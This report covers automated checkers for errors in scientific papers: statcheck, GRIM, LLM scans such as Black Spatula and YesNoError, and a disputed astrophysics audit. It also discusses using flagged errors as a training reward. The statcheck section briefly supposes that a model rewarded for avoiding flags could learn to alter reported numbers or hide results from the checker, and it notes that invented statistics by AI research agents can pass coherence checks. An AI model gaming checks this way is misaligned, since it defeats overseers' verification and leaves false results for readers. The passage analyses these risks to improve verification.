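# Automated detection of errors in published papers as a verification signal

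## What error checkers look for and how their accuracy is measured

An error checker is a program that reads a scientific paper and reports specific mistakes, such as a wrong sum, a step in a proof that does not follow, or a number in the text that disagrees with a table. Each report is called a flag. Older checkers apply fixed rules to one narrow kind of statement. Since late 2024, several groups have instead given whole papers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One such group, the Black Spatula Project, started after a paper on black plastic kitchenware, skewed by a simple arithmetic error, had led many people to get rid of their utensils.

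The obvious use for an error checker is to help correct the published literature. Some researchers think the errors it finds might also serve as a training signal for AI models that do research.

### The missing reward

Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds the model gets better at whatever earns reward, so a careless scoring rule makes it good at the wrong thing.

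In mathematics and programming, software can often determine the reward without a human reader, by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek attributed its model's reasoning ability more to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power than to large-scale human annotation. It also found that dependable rewards are difficult to construct for tasks such as writing.

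Most research, like writing, is hard to verify automatically. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes even replication as "inherently non-verifiable", although the target result is already published. As a workaround, a language model wrote a scoring guide for each task, and a judge applied it three times to each attempt to reduce noise. The criteria included how closely the new figure matched the original and whether the model attempting the replication had cheated.

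Gains from training on checkable problems may not carry over well to other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics with an automatic verifier scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers. Training on varied questions from the web raised the score only to 35.1, while training on chat requests with a learned reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, gave 61.2. These scores are for chat answers, so they are only weak evidence about research.

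Systems that attempt whole research projects already exist, and outsiders have trouble checking their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of these systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. None of the language-model systems in the sample demonstrated an externally validated check inside its research loop.

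Human reviewers could supply the reward, but they often disagree with one another. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) cite a pooled kappa of 0.17 from 48 studies of reviewers' agreement on quality, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They instead train on the record of which journals published what, arguing that a field's accumulated decisions are steadier than any one reviewer's.

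Error detection offers a different remedy by asking narrower questions, such as whether a column in a paper's table adds up. That can be checked even if there may be no way to check whether the paper is good. If enough research errors can be broken down into claims this specific, a program or an expert could check them one at a time. Training could then use the results to reward a critic (a model trained to find flaws) or the generator whose work the critic examines. This approach assumes that flaws are easier to verify than quality.

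### Kinds of error

Researchers have not settled on one way of sorting errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, go by where the mistake appears: text, formula, table or figure, cross-reference. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, separate citations, numbers and mathematics from a general remainder. For experimental psychology alone, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ended up with 62 types. Six broad kinds recur:

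- Calculation. The percentages in a breakdown add up to more than 100.
- Statistical reporting. A paper prints t(28) = 1.20, p = .03. The test statistic and its degrees of freedom (the 28) fix the p-value, which for an ordinary two-sided test should be about .24, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong.
- Proof. A 2023 machine-learning paper took it for granted that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. Such a matrix never turns a vector by more than a right angle, but two of these turns in a row can exceed one.
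- Method. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, leaves out a statistical transformation that the pooling requires.
- Citation. A paper cites an earlier one in support of the opposite of what it found.
- Mismatch between text and table. The text of a robotics paper gives 500 optimization steps and its table gives 1,000.

These errors differ greatly in what a checker needs to catch them. The paper itself contains everything needed to catch the mismatch or the bad percentages. Catching a citation error requires a second document, and catching a method error may require knowledge of the field or unpublished data. Some method errors are omissions, so there is no incorrect sentence for the checker to flag.

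Errors also differ in how much they matter. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret them, or seriously confuse a typical reader. A wrong equation number or a typo that affects nothing else in the paper is minor. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Their checker rated the matrix error above as minor, but the human reviewer thought it was substantive.

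Error checkers assess a paper's soundness, not its novelty, importance or style. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats soundness, or whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, as the most objective of a reviewer's concerns. Soundness covers more than errors in the everyday sense, because an experiment can be free of mistakes and still be too weak to support its conclusion.

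### Confirming a flag

A flag is only an allegation. There are four ways to find out whether it is right, and they carry different weight.

Of the ways to check a flagged error, a mechanical test takes the least effort. For numerical flags, Zubeldia and colleagues have a language model turn the flag into a concrete calculation, use a second call to the model to confirm that the numbers appear in the paper, and then run the calculation in Python. For mathematical flags, they use computer algebra and a program that checks units. Such a test can show that two numbers conflict, but usually not which one is wrong.

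It is also at the mercy of its inputs. Text-recognition software dropped a square root from one paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined, and their checker duly flagged a correct formula. The tool in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 planted broken references and cross-references without a single false alarm, using fixed rules on the text. Looking up real references in databases went much worse, especially for PDF papers whose references lacked identifiers. Out of 379 of the tool's findings, a language model acting as judge accepted 14%, rejected 60% and could not decide on the rest. (A second model's opinion is itself weaker evidence than any of the four kinds of confirmation.)

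An independent expert can judge flags that no program can test, but experts sometimes disagree. When Ryu and colleagues had three experts rate 226 review comments on seven conference submissions, their ratings of whether a comment rested on correct premises had an average correlation of 0.64. The best expert confirmations include evidence that others can check, so that they don't have to trust the expert. For example, one flag in the study by Bianchi and colleagues concerned a theorem that a certain neural network always gives different graphs different representations. The human reviewer built two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, and calculated that the network gave both the same representation.

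An author's admission is strong evidence of an error, because authors know their own data and have good reason to resist admitting mistakes. A failure to reply is not evidence either way. The test set in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a published correction or a retraction, and each cross-checked with the paper's authors. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled a larger set of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, along with the comments explaining why. The reasons range from critical errors to policy violations, so a withdrawal alone does not show that a paper was wrong.

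Last, a journal may act in one of several ways. A correction (also called an erratum or corrigendum) repairs the article without retracting it. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the journal publishes a notice detailing the changes, posts a new version and archives the old ones. A correction can be enough even when a coding mistake has produced wrong numbers throughout the article, provided that the direction and implications of the results do not change.

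When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, has long listed clear evidence that findings are unreliable as grounds for retraction. COPE (2020) names miscalculation as well as fabrication as a possible cause, so a retraction does not by itself establish fraud. According to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, the retracted article stays public with a label, and the notice should explain the reason. If an honest mistake changed the conclusions but the underlying science appears valid, the journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version in its place.

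An expression of concern warns readers that editors have credible and substantial doubts about a paper but cannot yet tell whether a correction or retraction is due. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 guidance recommends one when resolving a credible concern will take some time, for example several months. The concern may lead to a correction, a retraction or no change, or it may never be resolved.

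Preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal's peer review, are withdrawn instead. On arXiv, a withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason but omits the paper, while earlier versions stay readable, according to the help page *Withdrawing an article*. The biology server bioRxiv also stamps "Withdrawn" across the old PDFs. Authors there typically withdraw preprints because they have found problems with their data or no longer stand by their conclusions, but bioRxiv may also act when an institution notifies it of fraud, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

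A journal's inaction is poor evidence that a flag was false. ICMJE allows editors to take no action on a paper if, for example, it is more than ten years old, because the authors or the data may no longer be available. Counting retractions will therefore understate how often a checker was right.

### Precision, recall and base rates

Precision and recall describe a checker's accuracy. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. The remaining flags are false alarms, so their share of all flags is one minus precision. There is a tradeoff between precision and recall, since a checker that reports only high-confidence errors tends to have high precision and low recall.

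An error checker's measured accuracy depends on what counts as a successful detection. When measuring precision, Ryu and colleagues count a criticism as a success only if it is correct and raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim, so a correct remark about a typo lowers the score. Bianchi and colleagues would count finding a typo in a formula as a success.

People use "false-positive rate" to mean two different things. Zubeldia and colleagues mean the share of a checker's flags that are clearly false, measured on papers in which they had planted no errors. They do not count ambiguous flags as false, so subtracting this rate from one gives a higher figure than precision. In medical screening, the term means the share of healthy people who test positive. For error checkers, that corresponds to the share of sound papers that are wrongly flagged, which can be tiny even when most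 flags are wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. A checker flags 60% of those 50, or 30 papers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound papers, or about 48. Only about 39% of the roughly 78 flagged papers contain a serious error, even though the checker flagged few of the sound ones.

The outcome depends heavily on the base rate, the share of papers that are faulty to begin with. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of sound papers wrongly flagged, precision is br / (br + (1 − b)f). Here is the same checker on different literatures:

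| Faulty papers per 1,000 | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 50 | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.6 | about 50 | 1% |

So precision measured on one set of papers does not apply to a set where errors are rarer. By the same formula, if 50 papers per 1,000 are faulty, reducing false flags can improve precision more than raising recall. Raising recall from 60% to 100% increases precision only to 51%. Cutting the share of sound papers wrongly flagged from 5% to 1%, with recall still at 60%, increases it to 76%.

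At the other extreme, some checkers flag nearly everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models read articles from eight journals and judged whether each contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Some of those articles surely contain a slip. But if a checker flags 90% of both faulty and sound papers, its recall is 90% and its precision equals the base rate (the share of all papers that are faulty), the same as picking papers at random.

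Recall is harder to measure than precision. An expert can find false alarms by checking the flagged items, but missed errors are scattered across everything the checker did not flag. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) gives figures for a related screening task, finding citations to journals that publish almost anything for a fee. If 10% of the citations labelled predatory were mislabelled, there would be about 220 mistakes in a small set. An error rate a thousand times lower among the remaining citations would leave about 645 predatory citations undetected.

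Finding hidden errors by random sampling is slow. If a share p of the items are hidden errors, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show that the hidden rate is no higher than 0.051%, a checker would have to examine about 5,880 citations and find no hidden errors.

Planting errors in papers avoids this problem. Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 errors into 15 altered copies of five papers they had co-written, and counted how many their checker reported. Litvak planted 100 in ten psychology papers. This lets researchers measure recall, because they know how many errors were planted, but not precision, because the original papers have errors of their own and an unexpected flag may well be right. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make by accident.

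## Statcheck and GRIM: checks by fixed rules

Before language models could read papers, psychologists had two simple ways to catch wrong numbers in them. Statcheck is a free program that recomputes p-values. GRIM is an arithmetic test, short enough to do by hand, that catches impossible averages. Both work from the published text, without the study's data.

### Recomputing a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe how statcheck tests a printed p-value:

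1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches the text for a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, written exactly as the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes.
3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It compares the recomputed p-value with the printed one and flags a mismatch.

Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.90, p = .04. A t of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .07, so statcheck flags the result. Because .04 counts as significant and .07 does not, statcheck calls this a gross inconsistency, meaning a mismatch that may change the statistical conclusion. The reported p-value may still be right, for example if the authors miscopied a t of 2.15 as 1.90.

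Statcheck allows for rounding. A paper that prints t(28) = 2.0, p < .05 seems to be wrong, because a t of exactly 2 gives .055. But the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck lets the result pass. It also allows for one-tailed tests, which count only effects in a predicted direction and so can halve the p-value. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any p-value that would be correct for such a test. (That would not rescue the first example, since half of .068 rounds to .03.)

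Statcheck's strict format requirement seriously limits what it can check. It usually misses results in tables, and it misses any result with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings and found that it missed results with a semicolon in place of a comma or square brackets in place of round ones. Statcheck leaves such results out of its output, so a report without flags may mean only that it could not read much of the paper.

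### Impossible averages

GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, who published the test in 2016, noticed that averages of whole numbers can take only certain values.

If 20 people each rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7, their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.48 would require a total of 69.6. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50. Either the reported mean or the sample size is wrong, or the mean does not come from 20 whole numbers.

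If N people each answer L questions and the researchers average all the answers, the possible means are 1/(N × L) apart. When means are printed to two decimal places, the test works only if N × L is below 100, since above that every two-decimal value is possible. The test also catches fewer errors as N × L approaches 100. A random wrong mean fails about 80% of the time when N × L is 20, but only about 25% of the time when it is 75.

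GRIM does not apply to measurements that can take fractional values, such as weights. It can also wrongly flag a mean if some participants skipped a question, or if the checker overlooks that a score averages several questions. *Tools of the data detective* (2025), a review of methods like GRIM, treats an impossible mean as a likely sign of carelessness and only rarely of dishonesty.

### What the first surveys found

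Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It found 258,105 test results it could read, in 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. The articles with a gross inconsistency made up 7% of all articles scanned.

Errors were much rarer among individual results. Statcheck flagged 9.7% of the p-values, and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The median article with readable tests had 11 of them, and so had many chances to contain an error. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results presented as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). That could mean that researchers check welcome results less carefully or round their p-values down, but journals may also be more likely to publish papers whose errors produce significance.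 Psychology does not seem to be unusual. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger) found at least one inconsistency in 49% of the articles with readable tests in 13 linguistics journals.

Brown and Heathers's first GRIM survey was far smaller, covering 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals, all containing the word "Likert", a common type of rating scale. Only 71 had data that GRIM could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had multiple inconsistencies. Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and received enough to check nine.

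All nine articles contained at least one real error, and three needed formal corrections. The causes were mostly mundane, such as excluding participants without adjusting the sample size or selecting the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula. This is a good result, but these articles were among the most suspicious in the sample, and not every flag was right. In one article, the flagged means were correct averages of several questions, and the real errors were elsewhere. Critics later used GRIM in *Statistical heartburn* to examine four papers about pizza from the laboratory of Brian Wansink, a food researcher who later had papers retracted.

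### How often statcheck is right

The psychologist Thomas Schmidt learned about statcheck when it flagged two of his papers. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) counted 35 flags, five of which pointed to real errors. All five were typos, and none changed whether a result was significant.

Most of the false alarms in the first paper came from a correction that Schmidt had applied properly. When data violate an assumption of the test, researchers can multiply the degrees of freedom by a factor below one, which raises the p-value. Schmidt printed the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom, which he describes as normal practice. Statcheck recomputed the p-value from the original degrees of freedom and found a mismatch, which it would not have found if he had wrongly skipped the correction.

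How much this matters depends on how common corrections are. Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni", a popular correction for running many tests, in only 0.3% of their articles. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his computer. In 2017, Nuijten and colleagues examined articles that mentioned corrections. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reports that they tied 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12%) to the corrections. For the Greenhouse-Geisser correction, the share was a third. So corrections probably explain a minority of statcheck's flags overall, but a large part of them in papers like those on Schmidt's computer.

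The 2017 study also compared statcheck with a hand-coded set of 1,120 significant results from 48 articles. Statcheck could read 685 (61%) of them. With its search for one-tailed tests switched on, it classified 96.5% of those 685 correctly and detected 85% of the errors among them. Using the same data, Schmidt put statcheck's precision at 60% and its recall at 52%.

Both sets of figures are arithmetically right. The 96.5% is only slightly better than the 95% a program would have scored by never flagging anything, because only about 5% of the results were inconsistent. The two recall figures differ because Schmidt also counted the errors that statcheck probably missed in the 435 results it could not read. Schmidt's figure seems the better measure of what share of a paper's errors the program will find.

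Schmidt's precision figure is based on the 48 flags that statcheck raised on the hand-coded results, and some of the flags he counted as false are debatable. Seven were for p-values printed as .000, which is impossible, although readers will understand that the value was tiny. Another 11 involved the kind of correction that he had used.

| What counts as a real error | Real errors | False alarms | Precision |
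|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the original hand coding | 29 | 19 | 60% |
| Those, plus p-values printed as .000 | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Those, plus corrected p-values with uncorrected degrees of freedom | 47 | 1 | 98% |

The middle row is probably the fairest measure of a program that checks reporting, though 48 flags are too few for a precise estimate. None of the rows shows how many of the errors mattered to a paper's conclusions.

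### The PubPeer reports

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University and one of Nuijten's co-authors, began a much larger scan. He posted statcheck's output on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* counted more than 50,000 reports covering just under 700,000 results. Each paper got a report whether or not statcheck had found a problem, and its authors got an email.

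Some authors were pleased, and Motherboard found several sharing their clean reports on Twitter. Others objected, including the German Psychological Society. Its letter, DGP (2016), conveyed researchers' worries that papers had been screened without their authors' knowledge and that the authors could not verify the results. According to Schmidt, the society also wanted all incorrect entries deleted. Schmidt himself complained that nobody had read the papers before posting the reports. He added that authors could not tell whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct, because PubPeer was known for exposing forged data.

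The reports did end with a warning that the results were not definitive and needed manual inspection. In a reply hosted by Retraction Watch (2016), Hartgerink pointed out that both people and programs make mistakes. He was already rescanning the articles with a newer version of statcheck and promised new reports to correct the false alarms it identified. One bug had made the old version misread a type of t-test in 151 of 50,845 papers. Fixing that bug would not have helped with corrected p-values, however. In May 2017, Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong comments had still not been corrected.

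A rough calculation supports the objectors. If statcheck flagged about a tenth of the results, as in the earlier survey, and a quarter of those flags were false, PubPeer would have received around 17,000 false alarms, each attached to a named researcher's work. An author who runs statcheck privately can dismiss a false alarm in a minute or two, but someone has to rebut one that is public.

### Cleaner numbers or better research?

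In *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (LSE, 2018), Nuijten presents statcheck as a tool for flagging inconsistent numbers that peer review missed. The publisher PsychOpen has run it on every accepted research article since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had adopted statcheck in peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Inconsistencies, including those that affected whether a result was significant, fell considerably more steeply in the journals that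 used statcheck.

The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, so other reforms may explain part of the difference. *Psychological Science*, for example, had also started awarding badges to papers with public data. Nuijten and Wicherts call their evidence preliminary. Still, statcheck probably had some effect, since it gives authors a list of mismatches to fix before publication.

The study cannot show whether the research itself improved. PsychOpen uses statcheck after acceptance, when correcting a p-value cannot enlarge the sample or repair a poor design. The correction still has some scientific value, because readers no longer see a result presented as significant when its test statistic contradicts that, and researchers who later pool studies get more reliable numbers. But *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers by AI research agents, notes that checks like statcheck and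 GRIM test only whether reported numbers are internally coherent. An invented t-test therefore passes if its p-value matches the other reported values.

Authors could also pass the check without correcting the error. They could change whichever of the three numbers is easiest to change, or put an effect size in the middle of the result so that statcheck no longer reads it. There is no evidence that authors in the study did either. A model rewarded for avoiding statcheck flags might well learn to do both.

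### Adding a language model

A language model can find the numbers in a paper, whatever their format, and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, so neither test has to depend on a rigid text search. The official statcheck package had not adopted this approach by version 1.5.0, released in February 2024, which still searched for APA-style results according to R Observatory's *statcheck* page. Pleunes tried using a language model this way for both tests in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University.

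For statcheck, Pleunes used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the results from 40 of the hand-coded articles. It found 805 of 869 results, or 93%. Most of the results it missed had no printed p-value and should not have been in the hand-coded set. The script flagged 64 of the results it found. Of these, 53 were errors according to the hand coding, and another seven were p-values printed as .000. These figures are not directly comparable with the original program's, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the web versions.

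The GRIM version did badly, even with the larger GPT-4o. In 30 articles with suitable data, it flagged 104 means, but only 20 of these were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked as inconsistent. It missed the other two-thirds, many because they were in tables. Brown and Heathers's notes were incomplete, and a few of the extra flags may have been right. But Pleunes found that the model often applied the test to averages of fractional measurements, where it isn't valid, and had trouble matching a mean to its sample size when the two were paragraphs apart.

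The two results differ because papers usually report everything statcheck needs from a t-test on one line, while applying GRIM requires understanding how the researchers collected their data. Pleunes also fed the model only 1,000 words at a time. Newer models can read a whole paper at once and reason far better than GPT-4o, so his GRIM figures are a poor guide to how well a language model could apply the test now.

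## Public scans by Black Spatula, YesNoError and an astrophysics audit

Interest in checking whole papers with language models took off because of one bad multiplication. In 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in household goods made of black plastic. The researchers estimated that someone cooking with contaminated utensils might take in 34,700 nanograms a day of a flame retardant known as BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake that the agency considers unlikely to cause harm over a lifetime. The dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, so for an adult weighing 60 kilograms it comes to

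7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day.

The paper printed 42,000. The estimated intake was therefore 83% of the printed limit, but only about 8% of the real one.

Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out the missing zero. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, then pasted the article into o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and asked it to check the math carefully. It found the error. This was impressive in December 2024, but the test was easy because Mollick already knew that the paper had a math error. One success on a known error also doesn't show how many false alarms o1 would raise on a thousand papers that nobody had checked.

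The journal published a correction that same month, changing the stated intake from close to the reference dose to an order of magnitude lower. The researchers said the mistake did not affect their overall conclusion. That is defensible for the chemistry, since the plastic did contain flame retardants. But many readers wanted to know whether to throw out their spatulas, and for them a tenfold change in the safety margin matters a great deal. The error was substantive by the definition that Bianchi and colleagues use.

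### Black Spatula and YesNoError

Steve Newman, a software engineer and entrepreneur, responded by starting The Black Spatula Project. Its volunteers wanted to know how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which combination of model and prompt works best. They coordinated over WhatsApp and Discord. A volunteer could paste a paper into o1, Claude 3.5 or any other model, then save the prompt and output in a shared spreadsheet. The project suggested testing on the withdrawn arXiv papers that Rao and colleagues had collected. Experts could sign up on another sheet to check possible errors flagged by the models in their own fields.

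Even getting a paper into a model was a problem. The project advises starting from LaTeX, the typesetting code that many physicists and mathematicians write in, because converting a PDF to text can garble the formulas.

By early 2025 the volunteers had analyzed about 500 papers for between 15 cents and several dollars each, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. The project itself estimated its false alarm rate at around 10%. If this is the share of flags that were wrong, which is the more natural reading, precision was about 90%. If it is the share of sound papers wrongly flagged, precision could be far lower (24% if 50 papers in 1,000 are faulty and recall is 60%).

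YesNoError, which the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht founded soon afterwards, was much more ambitious. It went through more than 37,000 papers in its first two months. According to heise online, several agents based on o1 read each paper in parallel. Each agent looks for one type of error, such as a miscalculation, and is trained on synthetic examples of it. A language model then merges their findings into one report. YesNoError lists flagged papers on its website, whereas Black Spatula's volunteers were contacting authors privately. When *Nature* reported on YesNoError, nobody had yet checked most of the flagged papers.

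Both projects needed people to confirm the flags. Newman told *Nature* that finding experts was Black Spatula's biggest bottleneck. YesNoError, which was funded by its own cryptocurrency, planned to pay for checks through ResearchHub, a platform that rewards peer reviewers with its own cryptocurrency. YesNoError had so far measured false alarms only on about 100 mathematical errors. Schlicht said that 90% of the authors had replied and that all but one of those who replied agreed with the flag.

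Nick Brown, the co-inventor of GRIM, got a very different result. He looked at 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged and told *Nature* that 14 were false alarms. In some cases, the system reported a missing figure that was in the paper. Most of the genuine problems seemed to be with the writing. If Brown's 40 papers were typical, the share of false alarms was probably between 22% and 50%.

These two results are compatible. Schlicht asked about mathematical errors, which an author can confirm by redoing a calculation, while Brown looked at whatever the website showed the public. A checker can be excellent at arithmetic and still produce a poor list if most of its flags are about something else. So Schlicht's figure is weak evidence of whether the other flags from those 37,000 papers are correct.

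The shortage of experts matters less if scans flag few papers. In *ai checks papers for errors*, lennxa argues that the shortage doesn't matter much, imagining a scan of 100,000 papers that flags 100 errors, ten of them wrongly. People would then need to check only 0.1% of the papers. But a scan that flags something in most papers would leave experts with nearly as many to check as if there had been no scan.

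Black Spatula also inspired a more formal study, *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (May 2025), which made similar use of withdrawn arXiv papers. The study compared how well reasoning models from several companies found critical errors, and used other language models as judges because experts were hard to recruit. OpenAI's o3 did best, and the smaller o4-mini gave the best value for money. The Unjournal's *Proposal for comparing LLM-generated reviews to Unjournal evaluations* sketches a possible collaboration with Black Spatula to compare AI reviews with the human evaluations that The Unjournal commissions.

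### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced the results of a far larger audit, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Handmer wrote on X that the audit had indexed about 150,000 astrophysics papers, audited 50,000 of them, and found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. The computer scientist Greg Durrett wrote a rebuttal, *In defense of astrophysics* (2026), with help from Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia. Durrett argues that many of the supposed errors are mistakes by the AI.

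Durrett's first objection concerns the numbers. The audit did screen 50,269 papers, but only for surface signs of trouble:

- wording typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research
- leftover chatbot text
- passages shared with other papers
- retractions
- forgotten notes such as "TODO"

This screening found very little wrong, and it could not have found an error in the physics. The 872 "major errors" came from a close reading of the 200 most cited papers and 459 added in a later pass. These 659 papers are 1.3% of those screened and 0.4% of those indexed.

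The audit claimed 1.3 major errors for every paper that Claude read closely, but the headline, by putting 872 errors next to 50,000 papers, suggests fewer than one error per fifty papers. Either the most influential papers in astrophysics contain many serious mistakes, or the audit counted many things that are not serious mistakes. That the errors were in heavily cited papers is unsurprising, given how the audit chose the first 200. At 1.3 flags per paper, the 100,000 papers in lennxa's example would produce about 132,000 flags. If an expert needed half an hour for each, checking them would take over 30 years of full-time work.

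Torrey then looked at some of the flags on papers he knew. The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on why heavier galaxies contain a larger proportion of elements such as oxygen. The paper reports that its simulations match observations, including how the relation has changed over cosmic time. According to the audit, this agreement "relies on mixing calibrations across redshift".

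A calibration is a formula for estimating how much oxygen a galaxy's gas contains from the brightness of certain colors in its light. Astronomers have several, and their results for the same galaxy can differ by up to a factor of five. Redshift is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light, which indicates how long ago the light left the galaxy. The complaint is that the simulations match the observations only with one calibration for some eras and another for the rest.

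Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations match the observations, but that the claim was not an error because the paper had evidence for it. He also objected that the audit's "correct" replacement was barely readable, was neither a full sentence nor really a claim, and relied heavily on a single calibration, PP04. Astronomers generally avoid doing that because each calibration has known uncertainties.

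Torrey was well placed to judge and had no obvious reason to protect the paper. Durrett notes that Torrey is an author of one of the papers that criticize its claim. An astrophysicist can publish an argument that Ma, Hopkins and colleagues overstated the match without thinking that they made a mistake.

Torrey also examined the fourth item, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae. A galaxy simulation divides gas into parcels that are usually too big to show one exploding star in detail, so the program distributes the explosion's momentum among the neighboring parcels, pushing each away from the star. The pushes should cancel out, so that the total momentum stays the same. But a real blast wave also gathers momentum as it sweeps up gas, on scales too small for the simulation to show, so the program has to boost the pushes. According to the audit, boosting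 each neighbor separately breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

Two parcels on opposite sides of a star might receive pushes of +10 and −10, which cancel. If the program triples the first and doubles the second, they become +30 and −20, leaving a net momentum of +10 instead of zero. Whether the paper is wrong depends on how it calculates the boosts and whether its claim of exact conservation was meant to cover them. A specialist could settle this by working through the equations or simulating a single explosion. That makes this flag much better than the one about calibrations, even if the leftover momentum is too small to matter for a simulated galaxy.

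None of this establishes the audit's precision, because Torrey chose papers he was familiar with and a handful of flags is a tiny sample of 872. Independent astrophysicists could estimate the precision to within about 14 percentage points by judging just 50 flags drawn at random. Until someone does this, the 872 "major errors" are best treated as unconfirmed.

### Why modeling choices get flagged as errors

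Every simulation leaves things out, and every measurement rests on assumptions that some researchers in the field dispute. A language model trained on much of the literature can probably name an alternative to almost any choice in a paper, and often a later paper that argues for it. The model could then easily call the original choice a mistake, but a published disagreement doesn't establish that the choice was wrong. Some of these disputes last for decades because each option has drawbacks.

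Papers rarely spell out their field's conventions, which makes the problem worse. Astrophysicists know not to rely heavily on a single calibration, so a paper written for them may not explain why it uses several. Statcheck had the same problem with Schmidt's corrected p-values, but anyone who could repeat the calculation could see its mistake. Torrey could quickly reject the calibration flag because he works on these simulations, but most people who saw Handmer's post had no way to do so.

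One way to separate errors from choices is to ask what the corrected sentence would be. In the black plastic paper, the correct figure is 420,000, which nobody disputes. The audit also had to propose a replacement for the sentence in the galaxies paper, but the replacement hardly made a claim. An objection that doesn't lead to a definite correction may still be a good criticism, of the kind a referee would make, but it should not be counted as an error.

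A checker's instructions can prevent some of these objections. Bianchi and colleagues told their GPT-5 checker to look only for objective mistakes and not to judge matters such as novelty and significance. Human experts accepted 83.2% of the 316 flags they examined. The restriction probably helped, though machine-learning papers may also contain more easily checked statements.

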